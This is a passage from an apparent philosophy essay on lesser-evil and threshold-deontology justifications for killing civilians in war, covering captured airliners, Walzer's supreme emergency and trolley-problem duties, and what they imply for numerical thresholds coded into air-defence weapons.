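Even defenders who meet the condition may do things most people would find appalling. At the break-even rate, they destroy ten harmless airliners for every attack they stop, because ten times 80 is 800. Someone who counts only lives has to be indifferent between that policy and a ban.

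An act consequentialist can accept all this arithmetic. For a single airliner, firing has the better expected result if the chance of a real attack is above 80 ÷ 880, or about 9%. With a 1% error rate, an aircraft the defenders judge to be attacking still has less than a 1% chance of being a real attacker, so an act consequentialist who remembered how rare attacks are would hold fire. The rule is useful because people under pressure forget how rare attacks are and feel nearly certain when an aircraft looks just like an attacker. Engineers could write the rarity of attacks into the software, which would weaken this argument for a ban on machine exceptions, but they would need a good estimate of p, and there is little data on events this rare.

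### When exceptions pay

The result changes a great deal with the inputs. In each row below, s is 95%.

| Real attacks among alarms | Lives saved (L) | Lives lost (K) | Exceptions pay if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 80 | 0.095% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 0.95% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 80 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 (a full stadium) | 80 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 | 4 (a cargo crew) | 1.9% |

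Better evidence can move the defenders down the first three rows. If they consider firing only after the airliner's captain has radioed that armed men are in the cockpit, a far larger share of the remaining alarms will be real. Once more than one in eleven is real, even firing on all of them would save more lives than never firing.

They can also make the test stricter. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of acting on ambiguous signals, deals with this choice. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window to decide whether to drive or cycle to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling in the rain is a miss. A person who drives only under black clouds will have fewer false alarms but more misses. Suppose that a very strict test recognises only half of real attacks but mistakes only one harmless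 airliner in 10,000 for an attack. Over 10,000 alarms, using it saves 400 people and kills 80 on average, which is a better result than a ban would give.

Shelling the village is harder to defend. The 80 villagers die whether or not the captors give in, and threats often fail. Blum notes that attacks on civilians may push a government to surrender or, like the bombing of London, make the country more determined to fight. If w is the chance that the captors turn back, then L is 880 × w − 80. If w is 50%, L falls to 360 and f must stay below 0.043%. If w is below one in eleven, shelling kills more people than it saves even when the attack is real.

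### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the defenders count every life equally. Blum notes that in peacetime, harming other people does not necessarily benefit the person who does it, but in war a state gains by harming its enemy. Suppose the passengers are enemy citizens and the defenders count each one as a tenth of one of their own people. K will then look like 8 to the defenders, so they will accept a false-exception rate of up to 0.95%. At that rate they would kill about 7,600 passengers to save 760 people in shelters.

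It also treats each alarm as separate from the rest of the war. An enemy who sees the defenders fire on airliners may claim the same permission and use it with less care. Blum describes how one side's violations lead to violations by the other, with no world authority to stop the cycle. Nagel, who is not a utilitarian, grants that utilitarians have strong reasons to respect limits that most people already accept, because an exceptional measure that works in one war may set a disastrous precedent.

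Exceptions may also weaken the rule itself. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, opposes them partly because they erode the main constraint on how people fight. Even slight erosion could matter. With one real attack in 10,000 alarms, exceptions save at most 760 lives over all those alarms, even if the defenders never fire on a harmless airliner. If other states copied the exception and mistakenly shot down ten airliners in the same period, that would cancel the whole gain. Blum replies that an exception limited to saving more lives might make people value civilian lives more. That is possible, but the formula cannot show how large either effect would be.

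Some of the omitted effects count against a ban. If attackers know that a city's defences never fire on airliners, they have more reason to capture one. Suppose this raises the share of alarms that are real attacks from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The ban would then lead to ten times as many deaths per alarm, and the defenders could tolerate ten times as many false exceptions. They could avoid this by keeping the ban secret, but a secret ban cannot set an example to other states.

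## Can a rule be binding and still give way to catastrophe?

Many people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save two others, but would find it hard to refuse if a million lives depended on it. Absolutists have to refuse in both cases and act consequentialists have to kill in both, but threshold deontologists try to keep the ordinary judgement in each. They hold that moral prohibitions bind until the bad consequences of obeying them pass a certain level.

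The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes and criticises Moore's view. On this view, nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough lives are at risk, torture becomes permissible and perhaps even a duty. Preventing something horrible can justify torture more easily than making people better off can.

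The threshold has to be high. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, argues that a theory with low thresholds would hardly count as deontology, because it would let people break prohibitions for trivial gains. Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on murder, though in the same essay he denied that breaking the ban is ever all right. Moore sets the threshold for torturing the innocent so high that real interrogators would almost never face a decision that met it.

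### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes two forms of the theory. In the simpler form the threshold is fixed, so it is the same however grave the wrong. Let H be the number of innocent people whom the forbidden act would save, and T the threshold. The act is justified only if

H ≥ T.

In the other form the threshold slides upwards with the gravity of the wrong. It takes a much smaller catastrophe to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If W measures the gravity of the wrong, and k is the number of lives that the act must save for each unit of wrong, the condition is

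H ≥ k × W.

A fixed threshold gives an awkward result for minor wrongs. If the threshold is 50 lives, which might be high enough for murder, then nobody may tell a lie to save 49. Cook expects most threshold deontologists to let the level vary for this reason.

A threshold matters to the captured airliner only if firing on it breaks a moral prohibition. Proponents of double effect may deny that it does, but Nagel and Anscombe gave reasons to think otherwise. Shelling the captors' village clearly breaks one. Firing saves 800 people and shelling saves 880, so if the fixed threshold T is 50, both are permitted. If instead k is 50 and killing one innocent person counts as one unit of wrong, killing 80 people requires saving at least 4,000, and the defenders may do neither. Anyone who proposes a threshold of fifty lives must therefore say whether they mean fifty in all or fifty for each person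 killed.

A sliding threshold can also treat the airliner and the village differently, because the passengers would die minutes later anyway, whereas the villagers would live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists hold that the ban on killing doesn't cover hastening an imminent death, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling person who would otherwise drag both of them down. Someone less sure of this could count killing a doomed passenger as, say, a tenth of a unit. The German Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning would not allow a doomed passenger's death to count for less.

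| Threshold | Firing on the airliner (80 killed, 800 saved) | Shelling the village (80 killed, 880 saved) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, T = 50 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Fixed, T = 1,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sliding, k = 50 | Forbidden (needs 4,000) | Forbidden (needs 4,000) |
| Sliding, k = 50, a doomed person counts a tenth | Permitted (needs 400) | Forbidden (needs 4,000) |

### Why fifty and not sixty?

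One objection to a threshold is that any number looks arbitrary. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis 1992) imagines that terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and, we can suppose, that Act 400 is right, so the murder must become right somewhere in between. But nobody can give a reason for choosing one number over the next, and the difference between right and wrong surely can't be arbitrary.

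Ellis argues that because threshold deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, not because of the harm it leads to, they have no common measure to show how much harm outweighs it. There is such a measure when a driver breaks the speed limit on a deserted road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but they know what matters, because the speed limit is there to protect life and limb and the driver is trying to save a life. Some deontologists reply that a wise person would use judgement. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", since judgement needs a basis.

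*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, a chapter in a 2018 volume on Alexander's work edited by Heidi Hurd, replies that deontologists already have to explain why the duty not to kill one person overrides the duty to save two. If they say that the more stringent duty wins, they can say the same when the duty to save a million overrides the duty not to kill one. This makes the threshold seem less ad hoc. But the reply needs a measure of stringency that does not assume the answer, and until someone supplies one, the threshold has no specific value. Moore's comparison with a dam, which Cook discusses, shows how bad consequences could build up without effect until they spill over, but it does not establish how high the dam is either.

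Cook proposes that philosophers find the threshold by asking people about many invented cases and averaging their considered judgements, since the theory is supposed to capture common sense. Different cultures may have different thresholds. Ellis had already objected that people must be able to criticise the morality of their own group, and that if everyone agreed on a threshold of fifty but nobody could say why, the agreement would only be a mystery. Cook answers that people can revise their judgements as they learn and argue. They can, but war makes the method harder to accept, because the two sides might arrive at different thresholds for the same act, and people under attack may well set a lower one for killing enemy civilians than for killing their own.

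### Vague boundaries and definite code

The most popular reply, as Ellis acknowledges, is that there is no exact number and the theory does not need one. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are plainly bald. Moral boundaries are often vague too. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield, 2016) describes a father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to be the one at which looking away becomes wrong. Nobody concludes from this that parents have no duty to watch their children. *Vague Value* (Dougherty, 2014) treats this as a standard pattern in which something morally relevant comes in degrees and there is a threshold, but no precise degree seems to mark it.

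Schoenfield goes further, arguing that if moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks, their vagueness cannot be just a matter of loose language or ignorance. Morality itself would then be vague, and there may be no exact threshold to find. People might worry about whether a borderline killing is permissible in a way they would not worry about whether a Kidd's Orange Red apple is really red.

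Ellis grants that wrongness might fade gradually, as red shades into orange, but replies that it still has to fade somewhere. We can see roughly where red ends, but nothing comparable shows whether killing one person becomes right at roughly 50 to 60 lives or at roughly 7 to 20. This seems correct. Vagueness can explain why there is no exact number, but not why the threshold falls in one range rather than another. The father in the park does not help, because the duty to watch a child aims at the child's safety, and we can use that aim to judge roughly how long is too long. The ban on murder, as deontologists understand it, has no such aim we could use to judge roughly how many lives are enough.

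Software still needs an exact threshold, such as T = 1,000, just as an air-defence system needs a set limit on the risk of hitting an airliner. The system then holds fire if it counts 999 people in the shelter and fires if it counts 1,000. Engineers could use a range instead, so that the system holds fire below 500, fires above 1,500 and asks a human in between. Cook also prefers a range, with a lower level at which breaking the rule becomes permissible and a higher one at which it becomes a duty. But a coded range has two exact cutoffs instead of one, and the system still needs a default for when no human answers in time.

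The count will also be uncertain. If the shelter may hold anywhere from 600 to 1,200 people, the engineers must decide how likely it has to be that the true figure reaches the threshold, and choosing that probability raises the same problem as choosing the threshold. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, reports the same complaint about limits on the risk of breaking a prohibition, which is that it's unclear where the limit comes from and why it should have one value and not another.

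Ellis thinks a threshold can be set the way legislators set a speed limit. The law's aim points to a reasonable range, and they pick an arbitrary point within it, without supposing that driving becomes immoral at exactly that speed. This is probably the best defence of programming a numerical threshold into a weapon, since the engineers would not have to claim that they had found the true one. But to reach this view, Ellis gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself and treats morality as a kind of extension of the law. If the rule's aim is to save lives, the range comes from comparing the lives saved with the lives lost, which is how rule consequentialists would set it. A threshold deontologist would need some other aim, and it is not clear what that could be.

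### One more person in danger

Suppose T is 1,000 and 999 people are at risk, so the defenders may not shell the village. A warden then puts one more person in danger by sending them into the shelter, which makes it permissible to shell the village and kill 80 villagers. The defenders do so, the captors turn back, and everyone who was at risk survives, including the newcomer.

Cook quotes a similar case from Alexander, in which torturing an innocent person becomes permissible once 100 lives are at risk. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close enough for the blast to kill him, which brings the number at risk to 100. They then torture the terrorist's innocent mother until the terrorist says where the bomb is. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, because the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

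Cook replies that the police wrong the man by using him as a means of making torture permissible. They commit two wrongs, and 100 lives are only just enough to justify one. If a million lives were at stake, both might be justified. This is a good answer to police who arrange the numbers, but it does not cover someone who wanders into the shelter by chance. The 999 people already inside would have reason to be glad that a stranger had come into danger, because only the stranger's arrival could save them.

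With a coded threshold, one person more or less can make a clear difference, which would hardly ever happen with a vague one. Anyone who knows the number could also change what the weapon does by moving people around or altering the records it uses to estimate how many are in the shelter.

### What happens past the threshold

Suppose 10,000 people are in danger, and defenders can save all but ten of them by killing 80 villagers. Killing five more villagers would save the last ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that threshold deontologists have not settled how to reason at this point. If only consequences count once the threshold is passed, the defenders should kill the five, because ten lives are more than five. But the rule would have protected those five villagers if only ten people had been in danger from the start. They lose that protection because of a catastrophe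 that the defenders can avert without killing them. Applying a sliding threshold to each further killing avoids this result. If the ratio is fifty to one, the defenders may kill five more villagers only if doing so saves at least 250 more people.

Alexander raises a related problem about stopping. This time the terrorist has 100 hostages in different places, so the police may torture the mother. The terrorist then reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now at risk, so it seems the police must stop. They would then have tortured someone to save one person, and the other 99 would have mattered only because they brought the total high enough to permit the torture.

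Cook answers that the police should carry on, because the torture saves 100 lives in total and this justifies it throughout. But he also accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible, and the police could not have known this when they began. A weapon that keeps updating its count would face the same difficulty. If people fled the shelter during the shelling, the number at risk might fall below the threshold, and the weapon would stop with some villagers dead and the captors still on their way. To prevent this, engineers would have to make it count everyone the whole operation was expected to save, and accept that this estimate might be wrong.

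### Is it consequentialism after all?

Some critics think that threshold deontology is consequentialism with an extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, suggests that a sliding threshold may give the same verdict in every case as a consequentialism that gives special weight to what the agent does. For a choice between acting and refraining, the reasoning is short. The condition H ≥ k × W is the same as

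H − k × W ≥ 0.

Suppose a commander counts each death the defenders cause as fifty times as bad as a death they fail to prevent, and acts only if the total comes out no worse. This commander follows exactly the sliding rule with k = 50, so the rule reduces the prohibition on killing to a large weight in a sum.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky makes a milder complaint, that anyone who lets consequences override rules above a threshold holds a mixture of two theories and should not call it deontology. Cook replies that with a threshold of fifty to one, the mixture is mostly deontology. This reply may settle what to call the theory, but it does not answer the argument about the sum.

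A better answer, from Johnson (2019) in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, is that the prohibition still applies past the threshold. Johnson uses the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a constraint, which is acting against it, and *violating* it, which is acting against it impermissibly. Someone who kills past the threshold infringes the constraint without violating it.

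Johnson supports this by comparing two people. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb by killing an innocent bystander in whose body someone has put the detonator. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. Claudia can be proud and excited, but if Janik felt the same way, we would worry about Janik's character. Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, which includes anguish and feelings of guilt over something one was nevertheless right to do. It often comes with a duty to make amends.

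A consequentialist could reply that these feelings are useful because people who kill without remorse are dangerous, and that the feelings therefore do not prove the prohibition is still in force. But Johnson's account, unlike a weighted sum, implies that someone compromised the victim's dignity and may owe reparation for it.

None of this affects the decision to fire, because a threshold deontologist with a sliding scale and a weighted consequentialist could give a weapon the same code. Any remorse or amends would have to come from the people who approved the code or ordered its use.

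### Supreme emergency

The best-known version of the threshold in war is Michael Walzer's supreme emergency, a threat both imminent and catastrophic that may override the ban on attacking civilians. Outside such emergencies, Walzer holds that civilians have a fundamental right not to be attacked at any time. Bellamy traces the idea of supreme emergency to Winston Churchill, who argued that Britain's supreme emergency in 1940 made it necessary to bomb German cities.

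Walzer allows the rules to give way only when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". An imminent danger is present and real, not one leaders fear for the future, and so close that they have no other means of fighting and winning. Every country at war thinks it is in great danger, but most wars are about relative gains, so Walzer also requires that defeat threaten a disaster for the political community, such as a large-scale massacre.

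Walzer's threshold depends on the kind of disaster, not the number of lives lost. The captured airliner poses an imminent danger, but losing 800 people in a shelter, though terrible, would not destroy the community, so his exception would not let the defenders shell the village.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. Nazism was the ultimate threat of this kind, and in 1940 a German victory seemed close. Walzer thought Britain was justified in attacking cities from then until 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Germany had suffered its first reversals. A Nazi victory would still have been as horrifying, but it was no longer imminent, so one of the two conditions was no longer met. Britain kept bombing cities, and Walzer condemned the later raids.

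An emergency exception has to end when the emergency does. If Britain had written one into a weapon's software in 1940, someone would have had to notice in 1942 that it no longer applied and remove it. In fact, Britain continued its bombing campaign until the last months of the war.

### Dirty hands

Walzer thought that the killing still carries guilt in an emergency. In an earlier essay he had argued that nobody can govern without sometimes overriding basic moral principles for a greater good. Rulers may even have a duty to do this, but they incur guilt when they do. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. On this view, a leader who refuses to act in a supreme emergency is also at fault, for putting personal values above the community's safety.

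Walzer therefore agreed with the British leadership's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, after the war. But the politicians had approved the bombing themselves, so leaving the officer who carried it out to bear the disgrace was an odd way for them to acknowledge guilt.

It is also hard to see how someone can act rightly and still be guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a similar idea, that a person might deserve praise for a wrong act, because it leaves unclear whether someone facing the choice should try to avoid the wrong or earn the praise. Johnson avoids this problem by keeping the remorse but denying that the act is wrong. The philosopher Brian Orend, by contrast, calls a supreme emergency a moral tragedy and, like Nagel, accepts that every option may be wrong. That may fit how such choices feel, but leaders still need a way to tell which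 option is least wrong.

### The case against Walzer's exception

Bellamy argues that Walzer contradicts himself. If civilians have a fundamental right not to be attacked, they cannot lose it because some other country is in danger, and Walzer ends up calculating like the utilitarians he criticises elsewhere. A threshold deontologist can answer that there is no contradiction, because a right may be very weighty without being absolute. It is harder to say where the threshold should be. Setting it at the destruction of a community at least gives a reason, which setting it at "fifty lives" does not. But it also treats the survival of a community as worth more than the lives of the individuals in it. The two conditions do not prevent a small nation from killing more enemy civilians than it has citizens.

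Bellamy also objects that Britain had alternatives. Walzer admitted that the example was partly a thought experiment, in which Britain stood alone and could fight back only by bombing cities. In fact, Australia, Canada and India were giving considerable help. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had favoured attacks on cities long before 1940. Its first head, Hugh Trenchard, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army, while the RAF's was to defeat the enemy nation. In lectures between 1931 and 1934, the RAF officer John Slessor proposed instead using aircraft to attack supply lines, communications and headquarters, and to support troops. American aircraft attacked supply lines with great effect just before the Normandy landings in 1944. Bellamy argues that ministers would have had more options in 1940 if the RAF had followed Slessor.

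This is a strong objection to the example but a weaker one to the principle. Ministers in 1940 had to use the air force they had, whoever was to blame for how it had been built. Bellamy's point is more convincing as advice about preparation, because armed forces that rule out attacks on civilians in advance have a strong reason to develop other ways to defend themselves.

Bellamy also doubts that bombing cities helped. Bombs dropped on cities could not be used against the enemy's army, and German production was more than three times as high in July 1944 as in February 1942. Britain survived in 1940 and 1941 because the German air force failed to win control of the skies. Bellamy concludes that leaders can judge only afterwards whether an emergency measure was useful, so the doctrine cannot guide them at the time. That goes too far, since people can act on reasonable expectations. But the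 expectations in this case were weak, and even Trenchard admitted he was unsure the bombing would work. Walzer's two conditions cover the danger and the lack of other means. There should probably be a third, requiring good evidence that killing civilians would avert the danger.

Bellamy would drop Walzer's exception, keep the ban on deliberate attacks on civilians absolute, and relax proportionality instead. In a supreme emergency, pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, even though more of their bombs would miss. Soldiers in doubt could assume that a person is a combatant, although Additional Protocol I requires the opposite assumption. Small nuclear weapons might even be permissible against concentrations of troops. Bellamy expects fewer civilians to die than under Walzer's exception but admits that nobody can prove it. The difference might be slight for civilians who live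 near a barracks, because much of the killing that Walzer permits as an exception could continue as incidental harm.

### Who may invoke it

Walzer writes about the decisions of political leaders, not of individual soldiers or crews. Which leaders may claim the exception is less clear. Nicholas Wheeler reads Walzer as asking for more caution when the threat is to a single state than when it is to all humanity. Bellamy replies that Walzer plainly lets a single political community claim the exception.

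A political community need not be a recognised state, and its leaders need not be fighting for a good cause. Bellamy gives the example of the Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. They could have argued that defeat would lead to massacre and expulsion, and that their survival required overriding the rights of Bosnian and Kosovar civilians. Bellamy does not find this argument plausible, but Walzer's doctrine leaves room for it. Two enemies could even make it at the same time, each citing the other's attacks on civilians as proof of the danger.

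Realists, who think states will do whatever their survival requires, would expect any leader to be able to make a plausible case for using the exception. Walzer's conditions are meant to be strict enough to prevent this. But the leaders who want to use the exception also judge whether the conditions hold, and they do so when they are most afraid of losing.

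## Is choosing the lesser evil a permission or a duty?

Moore thought that torture past his threshold might be a duty and not merely permissible. Suppose the defenders would be justified in shooting down the captured airliner. If they are only permitted to fire, they can also hold fire without doing wrong, although 800 people in the shelter will die, but if they have a duty to fire, holding fire is wrong.

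### How liability and lesser evil differ

In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) contrasts two rescues. In one, a passer-by kills a villain because nothing else will save the villain's victim. In the other, someone rushing to save an infant at the edge of a cliff knocks down a bystander, bruising their ribs. Both rescuers act rightly. But the villain was liable to be killed and has no complaint, whereas the second rescuer infringed the bystander's rights and owes them an apology or compensation.

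Rodin argues that both justifications involve weighing the same fourteen factors. Eight are about the person who threatens harm, and six are about the person who inflicts harm to prevent it.

| The person who threatens harm | The person who prevents it |
|---|---|
| Size of the threatened harm | Size of the defensive harm |
| Probability of the threatened harm | Probability that the defence will work |
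| Responsibility for the threat | Responsibility for the threat |
| Intention | Intention |
| Whether they do the harm or allow it | Whether they do the harm or allow it |
| Aggravating circumstances, such as a duty of care | Existing duties of care |
| Any justification for the threat | |
| Closeness to the harm in time and causation | |

Defensive harm is justified if the factors on the left exceed those on the right "in the relevant way". Rodin gives no ratio, and what counts as exceeding differs greatly between liability and lesser evil.

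When an attacker is liable to be killed, the good achieved need not be larger than the harm. Rodin compares the defender with each attacker separately, so a victim may kill fifty villains to save one life. The victim's death need not be likely either. If someone forces you to play Russian roulette with one bullet in ten chambers, you may kill them, although you would probably have survived. Harm to outsiders does not affect liability, so a villain who is a surgeon is still liable even if five patients will die without the surgeon's help.

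A lesser-evil justification must count the harm to everyone, including the surgeon's patients and the attackers, though harm to someone liable counts for less. The good must exceed the total harm by a margin that depends on what people stand to lose. You may burn an acre of someone's land to stop a fire from destroying five acres, but Rodin holds that you may not intentionally kill one innocent person to save five. Killing as a side effect is easier to justify, but police may not shoot a bystander as a side effect of saving one other person. Philosophers usually assume that killing one person as a side effect is justified only if it saves five.

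Rodin uses compensation to explain the difference between land and lives. If you burn the land, the owner's right turns into a right to payment. A dead person can receive nothing, so the right disappears. Rodin concludes that intentionally killing someone who is not liable is almost never justified, and that armies have been far too ready to kill civilians as a side effect. But nobody can compensate the people in the shelter for their deaths either, so this argument, like the one from the separateness of persons, relies on the difference between killing people and failing to save them.

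Rodin also argues that a benefit that comes from an unintended harm cannot help to justify that harm. Suppose a surgeon drives home at 200 miles per hour to keep a promise, reasoning that if the car kills a pedestrian, the organs will save a patient. The surgeon cannot count the patient's life as offsetting the pedestrian's death. Rodin applies this to Israel's 2008 campaign in Gaza, when some officials suggested that unintended harm to residents was useful because it discouraged support for Hamas attacks. Likewise, if the deaths of the airliner's passengers would deter future hijackers, the defenders could not count that deterrence in favour of firing.

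Liability and lesser evil can also conflict. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, 500 soldiers are wrongly holding ten innocent people prisoner. Rodin thinks each soldier is liable, so the prisoners would wrong none of them by killing them to escape. But 500 deaths are such a great evil that the prisoners should not do it. In this case, choosing the lesser evil is a duty not to kill. It is harder to say whether there can also be a duty to kill people who are not liable.

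### Why lesser-evil reasoning has spread

Walzer had little need for lesser-evil reasoning outside supreme emergencies, because he held that all soldiers lose their right to life by fighting. McMahan rejected this in *Killing in War* (2009). Someone who fights to stop a massacre threatens the killers' lives but surely keeps the right to life. McMahan based liability on responsibility for an unjust threat instead.

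Lazar (2010) argued in *The responsibility dilemma for killing in war* that this view leads either to near-total war or to contingent pacifism, which holds that wars could be justified in principle but almost never are in practice. Which one follows depends on how much responsibility makes someone liable to be killed. If a little is enough, nearly every soldier on the unjust side is liable, but so are many civilians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as much as a quarter of an industrialised country's population may work in war-related industries, and many other people pay taxes and vote. If a lot is required, civilians are not liable, but neither are many soldiers. Some are too frightened or inept to contribute much, and S. L. A. Marshall claimed in much-cited research that only 15–25% of Allied soldiers who could have fired their weapons in the Second World War did so.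 An army cannot tell these soldiers from the rest, so it could hardly fight without killing people who keep their right to life.

McMahan answers that almost all civilians are less responsible than any soldier on their side. Lazar replies that, under McMahan's own theory, this difference is too weak a ground for protecting them. Under that theory, when someone must die, whoever is most responsible for the situation is liable, even if that person is only slightly responsible. A munitions worker would then be liable to be killed if that were necessary to save someone wholly innocent.

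McMahan also suggested that soldiers can be liable because they are responsible for the enemy's reasonable belief that they are liable. Suppose a police officer kills a prankster who is pretending to be a suicide bomber. The prankster is to blame for the officer's mistake, but it is doubtful that this makes the killing objectively right. Most philosophers also agree that many soldiers are not to blame for the injustice of their war.

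In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) combines the two justifications. A person who mistakenly but reasonably thinks it permissible to put others at risk is liable to only part of the harm of being killed. That part equals the harm they risk causing multiplied by their degree of responsibility. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, and a soldier who is certain to kill someone is 10% responsible, the soldier is liable to 10 units. Killing the soldier inflicts another 90, which must be justified as a lesser evil than the victim's loss of 100.

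This avoids treating a barely responsible soldier like a murderer. But nearly all the justification now comes from lesser evil, and the margin is small. If it takes five lives to justify killing one bystander as a side effect, it is hard to see how 100 units against 90 could justify killing someone on purpose. For the killing to be justified, the soldier's role in the threat would have to matter in some way that the multiplication leaves out.

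Lazar's own answer also combines liability and lesser evil. He sets a high bar for liability, so most civilians keep their right to life, but so do many soldiers. He then argues that killing an innocent soldier still wrongs that soldier, but is less seriously wrong than killing an innocent civilian. This is partly because soldiers stand between the enemy and their own civilians, wearing uniforms and carrying weapons openly, so that an enemy who is going to fight will fight them rather than the civilians. A less serious wrong takes less good to outweigh, and ordinary wars may achieve enough.

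This is probably the most convincing way out of the dilemma, but it makes lesser-evil justifications a routine part of war. Soldiers who kill enemy soldiers break no law, yet on Lazar's view many of them override somebody's right to life. Rodin, who thinks lesser evil rarely justifies killing, suspects that the result may be contingent pacifism after all. If lesser evil can be a duty, soldiers may sometimes be morally required to kill people who have done nothing to lose their rights.

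### Must you turn the trolley?

Philosophers have mostly debated this question using an invented case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one trapped workman. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, traces the case to a 1967 article by Philippa Foot. Foot first imagined the pilot of a crashing aeroplane deciding whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area, then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram.

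Most people who are not consequentialists think that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, disagrees. Frowe treats such cases as rescues, and people ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless it would cost them too much or violate someone's rights. The argument has three premises:

1. You must minimise harm to others if you can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
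2. By turning the trolley, the bystander would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights.
3. Turning it would not impose an unreasonable cost on the bystander.

So the bystander must turn the trolley. The second premise allows that the workman has a right not to be killed. It relies on Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating one. Because turning the trolley is justified, the bystander infringes the workman's right without violating it. Anyone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley already accepts that justification, so this premise is hard for them to reject.

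Thomson, who named the trolley problem, eventually came to think that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. Her later view doesn't support the claim that turning it is optional.

Alec Walen and David Wasserman dispute the third premise. They argue that turning the trolley makes the bystander a killer, which is an unreasonable burden to force on anyone. The burden may be real, since people who kill blamelessly can suffer for years afterwards, but it is small compared with what the five people on the track would otherwise lose. It would also vary between bystanders, and it seems odd that someone with steadier nerves should have a duty to kill when someone else does not.

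### The case for an option

In *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) accept the second and third premises and reject the first. They begin with Frowe's concession that the moral reasons to minimise harm and the reasons to respect rights are sometimes exactly equal, and that the bystander may then do either. So the first premise is not strictly true, but Frowe could repair it by requiring people to minimise harm only when the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against.

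The repaired premise still makes options extremely rare if reasons that do not outweigh each other must be exactly equal. If saving five people exactly balanced killing the workman, saving five people and somebody else's leg would tip the balance, and the bystander would have to turn the trolley. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that reasons can also balance roughly. If two law firms offer you jobs that differ only in salary, a slightly higher salary settles the choice. But if you are torn between a career in law and one in philosophy, a slightly higher salary at the law firm probably won't settle it, because the careers are good in such different ways. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that saving lives and respecting a right not to be killed also differ in this way, so a slight addition to one side need not settle the choice between them.

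They add a simple model in which saving more than M × N lives is a duty, where N is the smallest number of lives that makes it permissible to infringe one person's right and M is some number greater than 1. If N is 3 and M is 5, the bystander may turn the trolley to save between 3 and 15 people and must turn it to save more. N is higher for a more stringent right, such as the right not to be killed as a means. If it takes 100 lives to justify pushing the workman in front of the trolley, and M is still 5, pushing him is optional when it saves between 100 and 500 people and a duty when it saves more. This gives a reason for the two levels that Cook proposed.

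The account's weakness is the width of the range. Saving three lives is enough to make turning the trolley permissible, but saving fifteen is not enough to make it a duty. By contrast, making one career's salary five times as high would probably settle the choice between careers. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer can answer that the right not to be killed is among the most stringent people have, so it takes a great deal to outweigh it clearly. Their figures are only illustrations, and a narrower range would still defeat the claim that options are extremely rare. Frowe needs a reason to think that the balance is always exact, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer say the 2018 paper does not give one.

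They also mention another possible defence, based on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good of saving five people might justify turning the trolley without requiring it. This would explain why turning it is optional without appealing to a rough balance of reasons, but a defender would have to explain why the good of saving lives does so little to require action here when it can require a stranger to pull a child out of a pond.

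In *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, Gordon-Solmon (2023) develops three compatible accounts. One relies on parity, a form of rough balance, and another on prerogatives, which in moral philosophy usually means permissions not to do what would be best overall. The third relies on permissible moral mistakes, which are choices that people should not make but that are not wrong. On the third account, a bystander who leaves the trolley alone might be making a mistake without failing in a duty.

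In *Must we turn the trolley?*, from Lillehammer's volume, Graham (2023) also defends the common view, arguing that Frowe's first premise is false and adding an argument from the philosopher Frances Kamm that the bystander may leave the trolley alone. The defenders of the option seem to have the stronger case, because the argument for a duty depends on a premise that even Frowe has to qualify. But they have not shown that the option remains when large numbers of people are in danger. In Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's model, it disappears once enough people are at risk.

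### "May fire" and "must fire"

These arguments are about a person at a switch, so applying them to a weapon is an inference. The model is for one victim, but multiplying N by the number of people killed extends it to several. The results below use the same figures and count a doomed passenger either fully or as a tenth of a person.

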